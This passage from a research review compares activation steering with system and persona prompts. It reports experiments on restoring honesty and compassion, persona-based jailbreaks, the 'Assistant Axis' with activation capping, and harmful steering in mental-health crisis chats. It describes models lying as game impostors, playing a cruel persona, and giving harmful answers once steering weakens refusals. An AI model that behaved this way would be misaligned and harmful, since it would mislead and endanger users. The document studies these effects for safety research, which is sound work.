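
These are the trait scores when they steered every token, including those of the system prompt, at one layer:

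| Model and trait | Good prompt | Bad prompt | Bad prompt, fixed addition | Bad prompt, target method | Bad prompt, mirror method |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama, honesty | 93 | 24 | 75 | 77 | 62 |
| Llama, compassion | 81 | 25 | 78 | 75 | 71 |
| Qwen, honesty | 94 | 31 | 80 | 66 | 54 |
| Qwen, compassion | 83 | 20 | 71 | 77 | 78 |

In Llama, the target method recovered 77% of the honesty and 89% of the compassion that the bad prompt had removed. Coherence stayed at 87 or above in all these cases. Herbster and colleagues appear to have chosen the layers and strengths on the same test prompts, so the scores may be slightly too favourable. But the methods also worked against a system prompt they weren't designed for, which told the model to insult people. In Llama, that prompt lowered the score for non-toxic answers from 89 to 20, and steering raised it to between 79 and 85.

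### Steering the prompt's own tokens

The result depended heavily on which tokens they steered. When they steered only the generated tokens and not the prompt, the target method's honesty score in Llama fell from 77 to 42. The unsteered score was 24, so only about a third of the improvement remained. The compassion score fell less, from 75 to 62. In Qwen, too, steering all tokens worked better than steering only the generated ones for every method.

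Herbster and colleagues suggest that steering the prompt's tokens weakens the malicious instruction before the model starts to write. Their explanation fits how attention works, because steering only the generated tokens leaves the instruction's cached keys and values unchanged. Steering the prompt may matter more for honesty than for compassion, because an honest answer has to disclose a particular fact, while a cold tone can be corrected word by word.

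### Abilities and repetition

The new methods are meant to leave ordinary text alone, but only the mirror method did so consistently. Unsteered Llama scored 82.2% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects. With honesty steering, it scored 78.9% using the mirror method and 65.8% using the target method, which was worse than the score of about 69% using fixed addition. With compassion steering, it scored 82.1% using the mirror method, 78.3% using the target method and about 75% using fixed addition.

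The threshold explains the target method's large loss. The logistic regression learned to separate honest answers from dishonest ones, and exam questions are neither kind of answer. In Llama, the exam tokens happened to fall around or below the threshold, so the target method moved many of them all the way to s. The mirror method moves a token only slightly when it lies just below the threshold. In Qwen, honesty steering with the target method lowered the MMLU score by less than one point.

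Fixed addition did more damage in long conversations. Over ten turns with a simulated user in distress, the share of repeated four-word sequences within a single reply rose from about 4% to 18%. It rose less with the target method and stayed level with the mirror method. Coherence also declined with fixed addition, but not with the other two. In the test with insults, fixed addition restored a civil tone only at a strength that ruined general usefulness. At the same strength in a nearby layer, a judge preferred the steered model's answers to the unsteered model's on ordinary requests only 6% of the time, compared with close to 50% for both new methods.

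The honesty vector also worked when the pressure to lie came from a game. In a version of *Among Us*, language models play crewmates and impostors, and the impostors lie to avoid being voted out. Steering only the two impostors towards honesty raised the crewmates' share of wins from 49% to 95% with the target method and to 80% with the mirror method. Herbster and colleagues attribute the change to honesty, arguing that these methods don't measurably harm the model's abilities. That is reasonable for the mirror method, but the target method had lowered Llama's MMLU score by 16 points with the same vector, so the impostors may have lost some games because they played worse.

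### Choosing tasks as an evil persona

Developers train models to be honest and considerate, so steering may have worked in these tests partly because it pushed the model back towards its trained behaviour. The task-preference vector that Gilg and colleagues made for Gemma 3 27B doesn't have this advantage, because it can favour either of two tasks.

They had the model choose between pairs of tasks from a pool of 6,000 and gave each task a score that best explained the choices. They then fitted a regression that predicts the score from the activation at the token that ends the user's message. They used ridge regression, which adds a penalty λ for long vectors. The ordinary regression direction w = C⁻¹c then becomes

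w = (C + λI)⁻¹c

where I is the identity matrix. As λ grows, w turns towards c, which for two groups of equal size points along the difference in means. The penalty thus weakens the correction that can make a good probe a poor steering vector.

Under six persona prompts, steering the two tasks in opposite directions moved the probability of choosing one of them from about 0.05 to 0.95 on average. The swing ranged from 0.81 to 0.96 across personas, even though the vector, added at layer 23, was never longer than 6% of the average activation. Steering only one of the two tasks produced about half the swing.

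Each persona prompt was one paragraph describing a character with preferences about tasks. The characters included a mathematician with no patience for creative writing, a slacker who avoids effort, and Damien Kross, who enjoys cruelty and rejects harmless tasks. When Kross had to choose between a harmful and a harmless task, the vector still moved his choice across nearly the whole range, so steering could make him prefer the harmless one. If the vector only made the model follow its persona prompt more closely, it would have pushed Kross towards the harmful task every time.

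The persona text came at the start of the user's message because Gemma 3 has no separate system role. Gilg and colleagues checked whether this placement mattered by moving the Kross prompt to an earlier turn of the conversation. The probability of choosing the steered task then ranged from 0.10 to 0.90, compared with 0.06 to 0.94 when the prompt and tasks were in the same message.

The same procedure failed in a larger model, Qwen 3.5 122B, even without a persona prompt. The regression predicted the model's preferences even better than in Gemma, but steering shifted its choices by at most 0.06. Raising the strength to 40 times the usual limit did not help. This was a pilot with only ten pairs of tasks. Qwen 3.5 122B is a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only some of its feed-forward parts, and this may make it harder to steer with a single vector.

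### When the persona decides what a vector does

Gilg and colleagues also added the vector at layer 25 while the model answered open questions. A judge rated how evil the answers were, on a scale starting at 1. Under the Kross prompt, steering raised the average from 3.14 to 4.9. Without a persona prompt, the average stayed at 1.02 at every steering strength.

One test question was what makes a meaningful life. The unsteered model declined to play Kross, the persona in the prompt, and recommended connection and growth. The steered model answered in character and praised a "betrayal delivered with style".

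Their explanation is that the vector represents what the current character regards as good, so its meaning changes with the persona. The regression's readings on activations from harmful and harmless answers support this. On average, harmful answers had readings 4.52 lower than harmless ones under the default Assistant but 1.15 higher under the Kross prompt, even though the text of the answers was the same.

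Part of the increase in evil may occur because the vector also weakens refusals, which it does even without a persona. At the strength that produced the score of 4.9, the default Assistant complied with 45% of harmful requests. The questions about life and values contained nothing harmful to refuse, but in the published example the unsteered model refused the role itself. Steering may therefore have made the model less likely to refuse the role, as well as making Kross more evil. With the opposite sign, the vector made the answers sound more like the Assistant again.

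A persona prompt can leave a vector effective but change which behaviour it produces. The additive equation doesn't account for this. Before using a vector against a persona, a researcher would need to test which way it shifts the model's behaviour with that persona in the prompt.

### The Assistant Axis

If a model can slip into many different characters, a single vector that leads back to the default one would be more practical than a vector for each trait. Lu and colleagues made such a vector from their recordings of 275 roles:

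v = (average activation as the default Assistant) − (average of the vectors for fully played roles)

They computed it separately at each layer and called it the Assistant Axis. At the middle layer of all three models, the axis had a cosine similarity above 0.71 with the direction that separates fantastical characters from sober ones.

They tested steering against persona-based jailbreaks, prompts that give the model a character who is willing to answer harmful questions. They drew 1,100 combinations of such a prompt and a question from an existing dataset. Without steering, the three models gave harmful answers in 0.5% to 4.5% of cases when they received the question alone, and in 65% to 89% when the persona prompt was included. Steering towards the Assistant at every token in one middle layer significantly reduced the rates with the persona prompt.

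The steered models usually still answered the question, but with harmless advice. When Llama 3.3 70B was told to be an eco-extremist and asked how to disrupt polluting businesses, the unsteered model suggested cyber attacks, while the steered one recommended boycotts. Steering away from the Assistant made models adopt roles more fully. Qwen 3 32B, told to be an economist, had said it came from Alibaba, but after this steering it said it was born in São Paulo.

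### Persona drift and activation capping

A model can also leave the Assistant persona without being prompted to, which Lu and colleagues call persona drift. They simulated conversations of up to 15 turns on four kinds of topic and tracked the projection onto the axis. The models stayed close to the Assistant when helping with code or writing, but moved away from it in therapy-like conversations and philosophical discussions about AI.

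The latest message mattered most, although the word "drift" suggests a gradual process. A regression on that message's embedding predicted where the next answer would lie on the axis with an R² of 0.53 to 0.77, but it predicted the change from the previous answer much less well, with an R² of 0.10.

To limit drift without pushing on every answer, they developed activation capping:

h becomes h − v × min(h · v − τ, 0)

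Here v has length one and τ is the lowest projection allowed. If an activation's projection is 2 and τ is 5, the minimum is −3 and the formula adds 3v, which raises the projection to 5. If the projection is 5 or more, the minimum is 0 and the activation doesn't change. This is the target method of Herbster and colleagues with the target set at the threshold.

Lu and colleagues set τ at the 25th percentile of the projections they recorded, which is close to the default Assistant's average. They had to cap several neighbouring layers (8 of 64 in Qwen 3 32B and 16 of 80 in Llama 3.3 70B) to get a useful effect, possibly because each layer's attention draws on the persona prompt again and can lower the projection that an earlier cap raised.

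Capping cut harmful answers to the jailbreaks by nearly 60% without lowering performance on four tests of instruction following, knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence. Lu and colleagues used these same tests to choose the layers and the threshold, so results on other tests may be somewhat worse. The jailbreaks worked at least 65% of the time without capping, so more than a quarter of them would still succeed with it.

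Capping also left much of the persona in place. When prompted to play a broker who arranges insider trading, the capped Qwen model still accepted the role but refused unethical requests or suggested legal alternatives. The axis apparently controls how far the model departs from the Assistant's standards more than which character it plays. A cap along one direction can therefore prevent most of a persona's harmful effects while leaving the character recognizable.

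### A protective prompt against harmful steering

The roles can also be reversed, so that the vector steers the model towards harm and the prompt is meant to counter it. If instructions always overrode vectors, the prompt should prevail here too. Chia, Wong and Pan (2026) ran such a test in *Multi-Trait Subspace Steering to Reveal the Dark Side of Human-AI Interaction* to study how chatbots can harm people in a mental health crisis.

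They used the persona-vector pipeline to make vectors for eight harmful habits, such as minimising distress and reinforcing paranoia. Even one vector at α = 2 could make the text incoherent. To combine all eight, they first found the directions in which activations varied most over 500 prompts. They kept only the part of each vector that lay in those directions, then added each shortened vector at the layer where it worked best. In Llama 3.1 8B, this lowered the average safety score in 20-turn conversations, on a 1-to-5 scale, from 4.1 to between 2.3 and 3.0, depending on the settings.

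For the defence, GPT-4o wrote ten candidate system prompts based on the wording of the harmful answers. Over ten rounds, the researchers kept the prompts that made the steered model safest, and combined and reworded them. They compared the best one with three generic safety prompts in 60 conversations:

| System prompt for steered Llama 3.1 8B | Average safety score |
| --- | --- |
| None added | 2.43 |
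| Optimised protective prompt | 2.88 |
| Generic prompt 1 | 2.62 |
| Generic prompt 2 | 2.66 |
| Generic prompt 3 | 2.38 |

The best prompt restored roughly a quarter of the safety that steering had removed, and one generic prompt slightly reduced safety further, so the effect of steering largely persisted here. Chia and colleagues tuned both the prompt and the steering, so careless wording alone doesn't explain the prompt's weak result. But it was a general instruction to a small model, and a prompt with many examples of good answers might have done better.

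The steering changed how the model supported people without weakening its refusals in general. On a standard set of harmful requests, the share of unsafe answers fell from 5.4% to below 1%.

### Adjusting the strength of a prompt

Researchers routinely try several strengths of a vector, but they usually test a prompt at only one. *Steer Model beyond Assistant* gives prompts a strength setting as well. In this paper, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) run the model twice for each word, once with the persona prompt and once with a default such as "You are a helpful assistant". They then exaggerate the difference between the two sets of scores:

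new scores = persona scores + β × (persona scores − default scores)

(β here is the strength they call α.) This technique is a form of contrastive decoding. It needs only the model's output scores, not its activations, but takes about twice the computation.

The effect on log-odds is simple. If the default prompt gives log-odds of z and the persona prompt adds P, the result is

log-odds = z + (1 + β)P

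At β = 0 the persona prompt works as usual, and at β = 1 its effect doubles.

A persona prompt alone can have a surprisingly weak effect. When Dong and colleagues told Qwen 2.5 14B to answer as a student who is bad at maths, it still solved 91% of school maths problems. At β = 1 it solved 31.5%, and at β = 2 only 11%. Instructions that conflict with the Assistant's helpfulness generally needed a β of 1 to 2, while 0.5 to 1 was best for instructions about format. High values also reduced accuracy when the prompt described a student who is good at maths, from 92.5% to 75.5% at β = 2.

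Dong and colleagues also told models to refuse questions outside a certain field, such as medicine. At β = 1, Llama 3.1 8B refused 61% of off-topic questions, up from 18%. It answered 73% of on-topic questions, down from 99%, though they describe its willingness to answer these as stable. That rate stayed near 98% when they replaced the default prompt with one that described an overly helpful assistant.

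How well a prompt resists a vector therefore depends a lot on the prompt. On a test of how far persona statements can shift a model's stated views, Qwen 2.5 7B scored 0.60 out of 1 with one statement and 0.85 with five, both at β = 0. The Big Five study used many statements to describe its extrovert, which probably made that prompt much stronger than an instruction to act like a weak student.

Dong and colleagues only tried to strengthen prompts, but a negative β would weaken one. Suppose a researcher steers the model in both runs and the vector adds kα to the log-odds each time. The subtraction cancels one copy, which leaves

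log-odds = z + (1 + β)P + kα

The example of an outweighed vector used the invented values z = −2, P = −8 and kα = 4. With these values, the log-odds of an introverted answer are −6 at β = 0 and reach zero at β = −0.75, so the description would have to lose three-quarters of its strength before the vector could change the answer. By weakening the description in this way, a researcher could measure how much it outweighs the vector without making the vector so strong that the text becomes incoherent.

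### Why the results differ

The table sets the Big Five study beside the experiments that combined vectors with prompts:

| Study | Model | Vector | Where added | Prompt | Task | Outcome |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Frising and Balcells | Llama 3.3 70B | Regression on trait scores | Last prompt token, every layer | Long description of an extrovert | Choose five of ten statements | No visible effect of the vector |
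| Herbster and colleagues | Llama 3.3 70B, Qwen3.6-27B | Logistic regression | All tokens, one layer | Instruction to deceive or dismiss | Open-ended answers | 37% to 95% of the lost trait restored |
| Gilg and colleagues, choices | Gemma 3 27B | Ridge regression on task preferences | Tokens of the two tasks, layer 23 | One-paragraph persona | Choose one of two tasks | Probability moved from 0.05 to 0.95 |
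| Gilg and colleagues, open questions | Gemma 3 27B | The same vector | Layer 25 | Evil persona | Open-ended answers | Persona became more evil |
| Lu and colleagues, capping | Llama 3.3 70B, Qwen 3 32B | Difference in means | All tokens, 16 or 8 layers | Persona willing to cause harm | Harmful questions | Nearly 60% fewer harmful answers |
| Chia and colleagues | Llama 3.1 8B | Eight differences in means, partly removed | A chosen layer for each vector | Protective instruction | Crisis conversations | Prompt regained about a quarter of lost safety |

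Several differences can't be the main explanation. Llama 3.3 70B responded to steering in two of the other studies, so prompts don't always override steering in that model. A forced choice doesn't make a persona resistant to steering either, since the preference vector reversed choices between two tasks. Vectors derived from a regression don't always fail, although the regressions that worked here may have produced directions closer to the difference in means.

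The injection site is a stronger candidate. Frising and Balcells steered a single token, while the other interventions against persona prompts steered many. In the honesty test, the target method recovered only about a quarter of the lost honesty when it steered every generated token but left the instruction's tokens unchanged. Steering a single token would presumably have recovered less.

Changing the persona text isn't always necessary. Gilg and colleagues left it as it was and changed how the model represented the two options. A similar version of the personality test would add a preference vector to the introverted statements and subtract it from the extraverted ones, so the model would apply the persona description to altered representations of the statements.

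The prompts also differed in length and relevance. The instruction to deceive was a closing line, and the personas in the preference test were single paragraphs. Steering could probably override both more easily than the extrovert's long description, which closely matched the test.

Training may have helped the vectors that restored honesty, compassion and the Assistant persona, because the model already tends towards those behaviours. But training can't account for all the successes, because the preference vector also made the default Assistant choose harmful tasks, and Chia and colleagues' harmful vectors kept most of their effect against a protective prompt.

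Finally, most of the other studies used measures that could detect partial success, such as a rise in honesty from 24 to 42. A count of chosen statements could miss such a change. None of these studies tested a vector added at many tokens against a description as long as the extrovert's, so their results don't separate the effect of the injection site from that of the prompt.
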